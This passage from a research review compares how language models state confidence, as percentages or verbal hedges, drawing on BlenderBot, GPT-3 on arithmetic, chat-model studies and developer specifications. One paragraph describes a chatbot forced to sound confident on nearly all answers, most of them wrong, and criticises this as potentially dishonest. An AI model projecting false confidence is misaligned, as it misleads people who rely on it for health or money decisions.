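Control over content was looser, especially for wrong answers, which the "same" examples never included. The original chatbot described the frogmouth (a bird) as a legless reptile that lives in fresh water, while the hedged version guessed that it was a freshwater fish. The high-confidence token also raised overall accuracy from 4.8% to 7.7% when the researchers applied it to every question, which shouldn't happen if it affects only tone. A plausible reason is that a model pushed to sound confident has to give an answer. Asked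 how many Von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, the original chatbot wrote that it wasn't sure and added a remark about the film's source. With the high-confidence token, it gave a number, though the wrong one.

### What the control achieved

Mielke and colleagues used two thresholds on the predicted probability to choose a confidence token for each draft. They tried values in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 questions and kept the pair that made the largest share of confident answers correct. Drafts with a predicted probability above 0.375 got the high-confidence token, and the rest got the low-confidence one. Annotators then judged the results on 3,793 other questions.

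| System | Answers that sound confident | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 28% | 13.7% |
| "Don't know" token on every question | 0.8% | 19.4% |
| Low-confidence token on every question | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| High-confidence token on every question | 96.5% | 7.9% |
| Token chosen by the predictor | 1.9% | 38.9% |

Confident answers became nearly three times as likely to be correct. Some of that improvement doesn't require the predictor, because when the low-confidence token was used for every question, the few answers that still sounded confident were right 22.2% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 4.8% to 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

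The drawback was that the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72. Going by the percentages, about 145 of the 1,062 were correct, compared with 28 of the 72, so the system lost nearly 120 confident correct answers but avoided more than 870 confident wrong ones. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a chatbot this bad at trivia.

However, its tone became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that a confident tone is one confidence level and every other tone is a second. AUROC then depends only on the share of correct answers that sound confident, $h^+$, and the share of wrong answers that do, $h^-$:

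$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac12\,(1 + h^+ - h^-).$$

Based on the published counts, the original chatbot sounded confident on about 80% of its correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.77. The controlled version sounded confident on about 15% of its correct answers and 1% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.57. The original chatbot's hedges were quite informative, because an answer that began with "I'm not sure, but I do know that" was almost never right. The controlled version moved about 1,000 confident answers into the hedged group, including most of the correct ones.

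This happened because the researchers chose the threshold for a high success rate among confident answers, regardless of how many correct answers that group contained. A lower threshold would probably have kept more correct answers in that group, and anyone could change it without retraining.

### Three settings, two in use

The threshold search set the lower threshold at zero, so the predictor never triggered the "don't know" token, and the system used only two of the three confidence levels it was designed with.

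The unused "don't know" level was hard to distinguish from the unsure level anyway. All three annotators agreed on an answer's tone only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for whether it was right. The classifier labelled nearly two-thirds of the "don't know" answers as unsure. Annotators also put 456 of the final system's answers in the "don't know" group, even though the system never selected that level. Mielke and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the minimum answer length. BlenderBot couldn't stop after "I don't know", so it added something it presented as known, and the resulting answer fits either label.

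With two levels, a draft with a 40% chance of being right gets the same tone as one with a 78% chance. The predictor's ECE rises from 0.018 with 20 bins to 0.202 with two. Much of that increase comes from the scoring, which uses each bin's midpoint as its confidence. Nearly all the answers fall in the lower bin, and the midpoint of so wide a bin is far above their accuracy of about 5%. Calibration error also rises, though by less, when Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 has to use five labels instead of percentages.

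### Keeping the estimate apart from the wording

A separate predictor is useful mainly because one estimate can serve several settings. A medical helpline's chatbot could hedge any answer rated below 90%, while a party game's chatbot could bluff. Mielke and colleagues also suggest having a chatbot sound unsure on purpose, to leave the other person room to answer. BlenderBot's pipeline produced only hedges, but a developer could print the predictor's number instead.

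Separation also lets developers improve the estimate on its own. The researchers had annotators label the test answers under all three tokens, at three times the cost, so that others could try better predictors without retraining the chatbot or paying for new labels. The estimate can also come from a separate language model. One with no access to BlenderBot's activations achieved a log loss of 0.164, matching the predictor that used them. A version of the predictor that used only the activations for the question, and not those for the answer, did somewhat worse, at 0.180. This suggests that much of what the predictor had learned was which kinds of question BlenderBot gets wrong, such as those that begin with "who" or "which".

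One drawback is that each part of the system adds its own errors, and the rewriting step alone can spoil around one correct answer in eight. Another is that the predictor gives the whole answer one probability, so when only half of a reply is true, a single hedge would suit neither half. For example, BlenderBot placed the White Stripes in Jacksonville, Florida, and Kid Rock in Detroit. Only the half about Kid Rock is true, but annotators marked the answer correct, and the predictor gave it a 73% chance of being correct.

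Anyone who can set the chatbot's tone can also set it dishonestly. With the high-confidence token on every question, the chatbot sounded sure of nearly everything, but about 8% of its answers were correct. The paper treats this as harmless fun for casual conversation, which may have been fair for a chatbot meant for entertainment. It is harder to accept in a system that people consult about their health or money.

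Developers could instead train the chatbot to choose the right tone by itself, which the paper leaves to future work. Other researchers have since trained Gemini, OLMo and Qwen models to hedge without a separate predictor. Such a model is simpler to run and can hedge the specific claim that needs it. But its phrase table is built into the weights, so a developer who wants "likely" to start at 70% instead of 60% may have to retrain it. A separate estimate looks better if one model has to serve very different readers, provided the wording step doesn't change the content.

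### Making the claim vaguer instead

BlenderBot's rewriting step was meant to keep the claim and change the tone. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) presents a method that changes the claim instead, replacing one the model is unsure of with a less specific one that is more likely to be true. A model that isn't certain a painter was born in 1874 might write, without hedging, that she was born in the 1870s.

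The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques for keeping the error rate below a chosen level. A developer typically takes a set of questions with known answers, tries different levels of caution, and picks the least cautious one that keeps the error rate under, say, 10%. The usual guarantee is an average over questions similar to those in the set, so it doesn't mean that each answer has a 90% chance of being true. When a more cautious model gives vaguer answers, the developer is choosing how specific those answers may be.

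On two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the method showed a clear trade-off, in which vaguer answers were more often true. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to adjust how specific its own answers are according to its confidence. The method can therefore work either as a separate rewriting step or as part of the model, much like hedging.

This avoids the problem of what a hedge means, because "in the 1870s" is either true or false and readers don't need a phrase table to interpret it. But a model can always be right by being vague enough, and "she was born in the nineteenth century" may be no use to the person asking. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* therefore argues that evaluations should consider more than factual accuracy. A reader who sees "the 1870s" also doesn't learn that the model had a best guess, or how good it was. And the approach suits questions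 about dates, places and quantities much better than yes-or-no questions, where no vaguer answer is worth giving.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should express uncertainty in conversational language by default and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asks for them. A developer can therefore switch formats with an instruction, whereas BlenderBot needed a special token. In the April version, OpenAI (2025) had already listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes.

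The sample phrases in the October version fall into roughly the same three levels as BlenderBot's. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" are for when the model has no leading guess. "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" are for a guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and a plain statement is for everything else. None of them comes with a probability, and the drift Liu and Cohan found in "I think" suggests they would be hard to score.

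OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. To see why, give the outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 4p, \qquad \text{hedged: } 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p, \qquad \text{no answer: } 2.$$

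All three options have the same expected score at $p = 0.5$. Above that the confident answer scores best and below it silence does, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 4 points, the confident option's expected score becomes $4p - 4(1-p) = 8p - 4$, and hedging is best when $p$ is between 50% and 83%. Hedging is best in that range only because a confident error now scores much lower than a hedged one. This is consistent with OpenAI's other advice, which is to express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. Whatever the points, a ranking like this rewards at most three kinds of response, while the Brier score rewards reporting every probability exactly.

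In the same document, OpenAI also treats needless hedging as a fault. Adding "If I remember correctly" to a correctly recalled, widely published value is a minor error, and replying that a company's motives are hard to know and all speculation is a violation. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI recommends rounding or giving a range, so "over 100" or "100-150" extinct species is acceptable but "127" is not. This style rule applies the same idea as *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, but without the statistics.

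The document gives no reason for avoiding percentages. Mandel and Irwin's evidence that numbers help readers weighs against the rule, but a precise figure could make an overconfident estimate more persuasive.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October 2026 revision, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty still includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, but that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The article doesn't mention percentages. The 2025 default appeared under honesty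 but dealt with wording, so it is unclear from the article whether OpenAI kept it.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a direct part in training the company's Claude models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules. His commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the qualities that make up honesty for Claude, a standard that either a percentage or a hedge could meet.

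## GPT-3 on arithmetic: percentages against five labels

Lin and colleagues were the first to fine-tune a model in both formats on the same task. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers as a whole percentage and, separately, as one of five labels ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom"). Labels scored better in three of the four comparisons. This is weaker evidence for words than it seems, because the labels were names that don't describe levels of confidence.

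### The tasks and the training examples

GPT-3 did much worse than most humans on questions like 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't become well calibrated by copying how people express doubt about arithmetic. Lin and colleagues used the largest version, with 175 billion parameters. Smaller models got so few answers right that they would have been reasonably calibrated if they had stated 0% every time.

The CalibratedMath test suite has 21 tasks in three groups. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in number of digits and number format (1000 or 1,000).

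| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? What is 25% of 1024? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100. |

In the main experiment, GPT-3 was trained on Add-subtract and tested on Multiply-divide and Multi-answer. Multiply-divide was a little harder than the training questions. GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, where many different answers count as correct. A model that had learned only how often it fails on Add-subtract would be underconfident on Multi-answer.

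To build the training set, the researchers took 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task and recorded GPT-3's answers, which gave roughly 10,000 examples. The target for each was GPT-3's average accuracy on that sub-task. GPT-3 correctly answered 897 to 952 − 55, and the target was 61%. It answered 17 to 6 + 5 + 7, which is wrong, and the target was 36%. Right and wrong answers within a sub-task have the same target, so this training can't teach GPT-3 to tell them apart. (Wang and colleagues' later formula, which mixes in whether each answer was correct, is one remedy.)

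Lin and colleagues explained in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that training GPT-3's stated confidence on whether each answer was right would have required reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needs a piece of text to imitate, and knowing that an answer was correct doesn't determine which percentage GPT-3 should have written.

The substitute target also limited how long training was useful. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right and states 100% confidence for that one and 0% for the other. Both confidence levels are exactly right, but training penalises them because the target for both questions is 50%. After about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the data, the model kept getting closer to the targets, but its squared error on individual training questions stopped falling or rose. The researchers stopped training at that point.

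### Five names with no order

Both encodings start from the same target. Whole percentages allow 101 levels. Each of the five labels covers a band 20 percentage points wide and counts as the band's midpoint (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%).

They first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but used the five first names throughout because they did very slightly better. If the paper lists the names from lowest band to highest, a target of 61% becomes "Confidence: dan". GPT-3 had to learn from the examples alone that "dan" means more confidence than "sam".

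Removing the labels' meaning didn't hurt, which is a little surprising. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024) describes a similar test on sorting texts into categories, in which invented label words did worse than meaningful ones but still better on average than no training. Labels that began with the wrong meanings did worst. One possible explanation is that a model already associates a word like "sports" with the kind of articles that belong under it, whereas GPT-3's associations with "high confidence" had little to do with its own accuracy at arithmetic. But the GPT-3 paper gives no scores for the ordered words, and a very slight difference could be noise.

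The comparison used the same questions, GPT-3 answers, underlying targets and training method for both formats. It reduced the number of levels from 101 to five, but it also replaced numbers, which were very common in GPT-3's pre-training data, with names unrelated to probability. People wouldn't use any of these labels as hedges, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can learn to use "likely" or "I'm not sure, but" well.

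### The four comparisons

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead and tested on the other two groups. Together with the main experiment, this gives four comparisons. The scores below are in percent, and lower is better. Squared error is the Brier score multiplied by 100. Calibration error is ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. The constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence, the value that scores best on the training set.

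| Training set | Test set | Squared error: percentages | Squared error: labels | Squared error: constant | Calibration error: percentages | Calibration error: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Multi-answer | 22.0 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| Add-subtract | Multiply-divide | 15.5 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Multiply-divide | Add-subtract | 17.0 | 16.4 | 20.1 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
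| Multiply-divide | Multi-answer | 36.3 | 30.5 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 30.2 |

Labels do better than percentages in the last three rows on both measures, but the paper says the two formats perform similarly. On average they do, with a mean squared error of 22.7 for percentages and 22.2 for labels. The individual gaps are larger, from 0.6 to 7.0 points, and the largest favours percentages.

The paper's evidence that the two formats are similar is a plot showing that they have high and low errors on the same Multiply-divide sub-tasks. This pattern doesn't show that the errors are the same size, and almost any two methods would produce it if some sub-tasks are harder to judge than others.

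The two Multi-answer rows are the best reason not to call either format better. On the same test questions, percentages do better by 7.0 points after one kind of training, and labels do better by 5.8 after the other. Multi-answer has only 16 sub-tasks, and the paper reports one score per setup with no margin of error, so a few sub-tasks could account for much of either gap.

The choice of format affects how impressive the paper's other findings look. Its main results table gives only percentages, which do slightly worse than the constant baseline on Multiply-divide, while labels beat that baseline in all four rows. But the paper's test of whether GPT-3 has merely learned simple rules, such as lower confidence for longer numbers, reports fine-tuned scores only for labels. A simple statistical model given the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a squared error of 29.7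 on Multi-answer, barely worse than the labels' 29.0 and much worse than the percentages' 22.0. On Multiply-divide its error was 17.7, worse than that of either format.

On Multiply-divide, the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own answer, without any confidence training, had a squared error of 10.4, lower than either format's. On Multi-answer, the same method had a squared error of 37.4, partly because when a question has many correct answers, GPT-3 divides its probability among them.

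### What five levels cost

Coarse labels must lose some information, and it is possible to calculate how much. Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is correct, $c$ the stated confidence and $y$ the outcome. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-y)^2] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The first term is unavoidable, since even a perfect forecaster can't know how a 60% chance will turn out. The second is the penalty for stating something other than $p$.

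Now suppose the model always picks the right band, the band has width $w$ and midpoint $m$, and true probabilities are spread evenly within it. The distance $t = p - m$ then runs evenly from $-w/2$ to $w/2$, and the average price of stating the midpoint is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} t^2\,dt = \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

For five bands, $w$ is 0.2 and the mean squared error from rounding is 0.0033, or 0.33 in the paper's units. Ten bands would cut it to 0.08 in the same units. Whole percentages are rounded down, which puts the stated value at the bottom of its band instead of the middle and makes the error $w^2/3$. With $w$ at 0.01, that is only about 0.003 in the paper's units.

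GPT-3 got almost nothing right on many sub-tasks, so the true probabilities were not spread evenly. Even the lowest label assigns 10% to an answer that has no chance of being right. But every probability in a band is within 0.1 of the midpoint, so using labels adds at most 0.01, or one point, to the expected squared error, however the probabilities are spread.

Resolution therefore can't explain the results. It could account for at most one of the seven points by which labels did worse in the first comparison, and the format with fewer levels did better in the other three comparisons.

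The larger errors come from picking the wrong band. The constant baseline's scores imply that GPT-3 was right on about 57% of Multi-answer questions, and always stating that figure would give a squared error of about 24.4. Percentages beat that after training on Add-subtract, but labels didn't. Neither format beat it after training on Multiply-divide, where targets above 50% were rare. The main difficulty with unfamiliar questions was judging how easy they were overall.

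Coarse labels can help when a model is badly underconfident. Suppose an answer has a 57% chance of being right and the model's estimate is 2%. Stating "2%" gives a squared error of $(0.57-0.02)^2$, or 30.3 points. The lowest label counts as 10%, so using it gives an error of only 22.1 points. This might be part of why labels did better on Multi-answer after training on Multiply-divide. It can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3 was also underconfident on Multi-answer after training on Add-subtract, yet labels did worse there.

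Wang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B is a cleaner test of resolution, since it kept the training data fixed and changed only how the targets were written. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 79.6 with three levels to 84.1 with ten and 86.1 with 21, but only to 86.3 with 101. On general reasoning questions unlike the training data, ten levels had the lowest ECE, at 16.7, against 18.2 for 101 levels and 20.3 for three. The scoring also put the three-level labels at a disadvantage, because it counted "high" as 75%. On an easy set like GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, a model that always said "high" would have an ECE of about 20.

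### Percentages missing from the training set

GPT-3 may not have had 101 levels in practice. Lin and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model writes a percentage such as "96%" only if that exact percentage appeared in training, which would explain why its calibration curves are so uneven. Add-subtract has 109 sub-tasks, so it supplies at most 109 targets, and many of those were close to zero, so the number of distinct percentages was probably well below 101.

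The standard training penalty makes this plausible. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability a model gives the exact target, not on how close its other guesses are, as both *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) and *REAL* (2026) point out. If the target is "61%", probability placed on "60%" is penalized as much as probability placed on "3%". Each example also lowers the probability of the percentages that aren't its target, and no example raises the probability of a percentage that is never a target.

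Under this penalty, then, percentages are arbitrary names too. GPT-3 could still have learned in pre-training that 60 is close to 61, or could learn it from similar questions that have those two targets, but the penalty doesn't require this. Each of the five labels covers many sub-tasks, so it appears in training far more often than most individual percentages. This advantage could partly offset the loss of resolution, although the experiment didn't test that.

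Untrained models also use few of the available percentages, but in their case because they tend to give round numbers. A later method, *ConfTuner* (2025), trains models with a penalty based on the Brier score, which does give credit for near misses.

### Averaging over confidence tokens

Even a model limited to five labels can express values in between. Before it writes "matt", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the other four names. The usual method, greedy decoding, keeps the most probable token and ignores the rest. Lin and colleagues also tried taking the average. If $v_k$ is the value of label $k$ and $P(k)$ is the probability the model gives it, the averaged confidence is

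$$\bar c = \sum_k P(k)\,v_k.$$

If a model gives equal probability to the 50% label and the 70% label, averaging them gives a confidence of 60%, which matches no single label. The same averaging works for percentages and can produce one that never appeared in training.

| Format | Multi-answer: greedy | Multi-answer: averaged | Multiply-divide: greedy | Multiply-divide: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
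| Percentages | 22.0 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Labels | 29.0 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

After training on Add-subtract, averaging reduced the labels' squared error most on Multi-answer, by 3.0 points. The percentages' lead there narrowed from 7.0 to 4.5 points, so most of it remained even when labels could express intermediate values. On Multiply-divide, averaging left the labels' squared error unchanged and raised their calibration error from 10.6 to 13.3.

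A gain of 3.0 points is more than perfect resolution could give, since five bands cost at most one. Averaging must be correcting another problem as well. Suppose a model puts 40% of its probability on the lowest label, 35% on the middle one and 25% on the one above that. Greedy decoding picks the lowest, worth 10%, but the average is

$$0.40\times10\% + 0.35\times50\% + 0.25\times70\% = 39\%.$$

The most probable label can be a long way from the model's overall estimate, and greedy decoding throws that information away.

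*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) develops the general principle that the best output depends on how it will be scored. *TRACT* (2025) explains that picking the most probable output suits a score that counts exact matches, while the average is the best choice under squared error, such as the Brier score. *TRACT* also warns that averaging can still give poor results if the model learned its numbers through cross-entropy. Regression-aware fine-tuning, a fix from 2025, trains the model on the squared error of the average.

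Averaging matters more when a model has seen few examples. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, by putting up to 50 solved examples in its prompt, and used averaging to measure its confidence. Calibration began to improve at around 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to the fine-tuned model's. However, the fine-tuned model used greedy decoding, so the comparison somewhat favors the prompted model.

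With newer models, averaging has mostly added finer distinctions. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, applied it to Qwen3-32B, which they had prompted for percentages but not fine-tuned. Because the model writes a percentage one digit at a time, they averaged the tens and units separately:

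$$\bar c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

Across four text classification datasets, averaging raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8–12 to 630–2,227. ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, and AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer values were most useful for setting a cut-off. On one dataset, a developer who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of the model's answers when using the percentages as written, but only 28.1% when using the averages.

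The digit method is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit are available only for the tens digit the model wrote. If the model gives 89% and 90% equal probability and writes "90%", the tens average 85 and the units digit after the 9 is 0, so the formula gives 85%. The true average is 89.5%. Single-token labels avoid this problem.

In either format, averaging requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The model also doesn't write the average itself. Lin and colleagues call the method less in the spirit of stated confidence, and a chatbot that used it would need another step to put the number into its answer. With labels, that step would have to round the 60% to one of the five levels or show it as a percentage.

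## Chat models asked for confidence in both formats

A chat model will state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase when asked, even without fine-tuning for this, so researchers can compare the two formats on the same model. The largest differences usually come from how the evaluator converts phrases into numbers. When researchers account for this conversion, neither format is consistently better.

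### Five chat models from 2023

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. One prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Another asked for a best guess and one phrase from a fixed list that ran from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

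They scored the phrases twice, once with a table of values from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey and once with a refitted table. To refit the table, they split the questions into five parts, set each phrase's value to how often answers with that phrase were right in four of the parts, and tested those values on the fifth. A phrase that never appeared in the four parts kept its survey value.

The results for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA look like a strong case for words:

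| Format and scoring | ECE | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.389 | 0.545 |
| Phrases, survey table | 0.306 | 0.503 |
| Phrases, refitted table | 0.125 | 0.492 |

Selective accuracy measures how well confidence ranks the answers. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the accuracy of the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, and averages the results, with higher scores being better. Like AUROC, selective accuracy depends on the order of the confidence values, but it also rises with the model's overall accuracy.

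The error falls by 0.264, or two-thirds, from the first row to the last. Refitting accounts for 0.181 of that drop. Both phrase rows describe the same answers with the same phrases, and only the values in the table differ. Selective accuracy didn't improve, so someone deciding which answers to double-check would have been no better off.

The remaining 0.083 may not be an effect of wording either. "Almost certain" counts as 95% in the survey table, so a model that overuses it looks slightly less overconfident than one that keeps stating 100%. The two prompts also produced separate sets of answers, which may not have been equally accurate.

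GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA is one of 15 combinations of model and question set. The table below shows the averages over all 15, with some additional rows for rescaled confidence values.

| Format and scoring | Average ECE | Average selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, as written | 0.220 | 0.712 |
| Percentages, rescaled | 0.101 | 0.712 |
| Percentages with two guesses, rescaled | 0.060 | 0.706 |
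| Phrases, survey table | 0.204 | 0.690 |
| Phrases, survey table, rescaled | 0.140 | 0.690 |
| Phrases, refitted table | 0.071 | 0.675 |

With the survey table, phrases had a lower error than percentages in eight combinations and a higher error in seven. With the refitted table, phrases had the lower error in 12 of the 15. The three exceptions were all on TriviaQA, where the percentages were already fairly accurate and there was little for refitting to correct.

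Refitting lowered selective accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations. One likely reason is that some phrases were rare, so their measured accuracy rested on a handful of answers and chance could put them in the wrong place in the order. The survey respondents' ordering of the phrases seems to have been more reliable.

### Adjusting the percentages as well

Tian and colleagues also adjusted the percentages, using temperature scaling, which raises each stated probability $p$ to some power $\beta$ and then renormalises:

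$$\tilde p \propto p^{\beta}.$$

They chose $\beta$ on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. A power below 1 makes extreme probabilities more moderate.

Rescaling cut the average error of percentages by more than half, to 0.101. Refitted phrases still did better in 11 of the 15 combinations, and for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA the gap was still large (0.125 against 0.256). Words may have a real advantage, but the adjustment may also have favored them, since temperature scaling sets one number for the whole scale and refitting sets one for each phrase. Refitting percentages the same way, by replacing every "90%" with the model's accuracy when it writes "90%", would test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

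Percentages did better still when the prompt asked for two guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers kept the more probable one. After rescaling, this version beat refitted phrases in 12 of 15 combinations, and its error for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA was 0.115. Tian and colleagues compare the improvement to the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The result shows that a small change to the request can matter more than the format. It isn't evidence that numbers are better than words, because the researchers didn't try two guesses with phrases.

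GPT-3.5's error on SciQ also rose, from 0.234 to 0.340, when it gave its answer first and its percentage in a second message.

They concluded that models can express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. This surprised them, given how much trouble language models have had with numbers.

These error values shouldn't be compared with those of other studies. Tian and colleagues say that they square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight. But the published values can't be plain averages of squared gaps, because such an average can never exceed the Brier score for the same answers, and one published value does (0.358 against 0.340, for Claude 1's rescaled phrases on TruthfulQA). They probably took a square root at the end, which would make their values at least as high as ordinary ECE with the same bins.

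### Hedges in the model's own words

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick from a fixed list of phrases, though such a list is convenient to score. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) let ten newer models hedge in their own words. They asked each question on its own, then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and then with a request for a numerical confidence score.

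To turn freely worded hedges into numbers, the researchers trained a small language model on crowdworkers' ratings, so it works like a survey table for whole sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 ratings that fell close to the average for their confidence level, which removed honest disagreement along with careless answers.

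Without the instruction to hedge, most models' wording revealed almost nothing. GPT-5's AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, was 0.504. With the instruction, hedges had a lower ECE than stated numbers for seven of the ten models on that set. But stated numbers had the higher AUROC for about half of them, and individual results point in every direction:

| Model and question set | ECE: hedges | ECE: numbers | AUROC: hedges | AUROC: numbers |
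|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 0.196 | 0.495 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.528 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.211 | 0.322 | 0.602 | 0.739 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was much better with hedges on both scores, and GPT-5 was better with numbers on both. GPT-5 mini's numbers had lower ECE than its hedges on SimpleQA but higher ECE on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. On NQ-Open, the better format also depends on which score is used.

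The ECE figures exclude questions the model declined to answer, while AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence. A model told to hedge may decline more often than one told to give a number, so the two ECE columns may cover different questions.

### Seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 smaller models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They compared four sources of confidence: the token probability of the chosen letter, how often the model chose it in ten samples, a stated hedge and a stated percentage. The prompts for the last two were almost identical, with one asking for "a linguistic hedge" and the other for "a percentage (0-100%)".

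Token probabilities were the best calibrated, then repeated sampling, then hedges, then percentages. The models favoured percentages that were multiples of 5. Stated confidence was sometimes below 25%, which makes little sense on a question with four options because a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

Asking for a hedge may also disturb the answer itself. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.11 when the model wrote only a letter, and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and gave five examples.

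Hedges scored better than percentages, but Terranova and colleagues scored the two differently. They used ordinary ECE for percentages and the distribution-based error of Wang, Lam and colleagues for hedges. The distribution-based error penalises vague phrases, which probably put hedges at a disadvantage. It can also favour hedges when there are several phrases, because neighbouring phrases share bins and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

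The results also combine models from before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This tuning generally made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved both hedges and percentages. Stated confidence may therefore have done poorly partly because some models were never trained to answer requests for it.

Token probabilities no longer did better than hedges when the researchers removed the answer options. They asked five instruction-tuned models 500 open questions per language, and hedges had an ECE of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for token probabilities. The researchers suggest that in a longer answer, token probabilities reflect how fluent the text is more than whether it is true. Both methods did poorly, with AUROCs below 0.57, and the models were right about a quarter of the time. The test didn't include percentages.

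To score hedges in each language, Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how they interpreted them. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence, and the speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that each answer seemed to express. The researchers collected these ranges for 80 answers per language, from seven to ten people each.

| Language | Average range | Answers that split readers into two groups |
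|---|---|---|
| English | 38.7–61.3% | 13.75% |
| French | 37.2–62.5% | 5% |
| German | 36.5–60.8% | 3.75% |
| Italian | 47.2–68.8% | 13.75% |
| Hindi | 39.0–68.0% | 12.5% |
| Japanese | 34.3–59.9% | 25% |
| Chinese | 41.3–65.6% | 1.25% |

The last column counts answers for which the readers' ranges formed two groups with a gap between them. In English, most of these splits were caused by one reader. In Japanese, many were real disagreements, often about double hedges such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a" (translated). Some readers took that to mean almost no confidence, and others took it to mean moderate doubt.

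Languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Some of this difference may come from the sentences rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate sentences for each language and its Italian hedges may have expressed more confidence. The true spread may also be wider, because the checks for careless readers excluded anyone who gave a maximum above 60% to an answer meant to express low confidence. Still, a developer who translates an English phrase table into Japanese may change how confident the answers sound, a risk that percentages largely avoid.

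English was the best calibrated language overall, though not significantly better than French. Of 84 comparisons between pairs of languages, across all the scores, 42 showed a statistically significant difference for hedges and ten for percentages. However, percentages gave noisier results, which makes real differences harder to detect.

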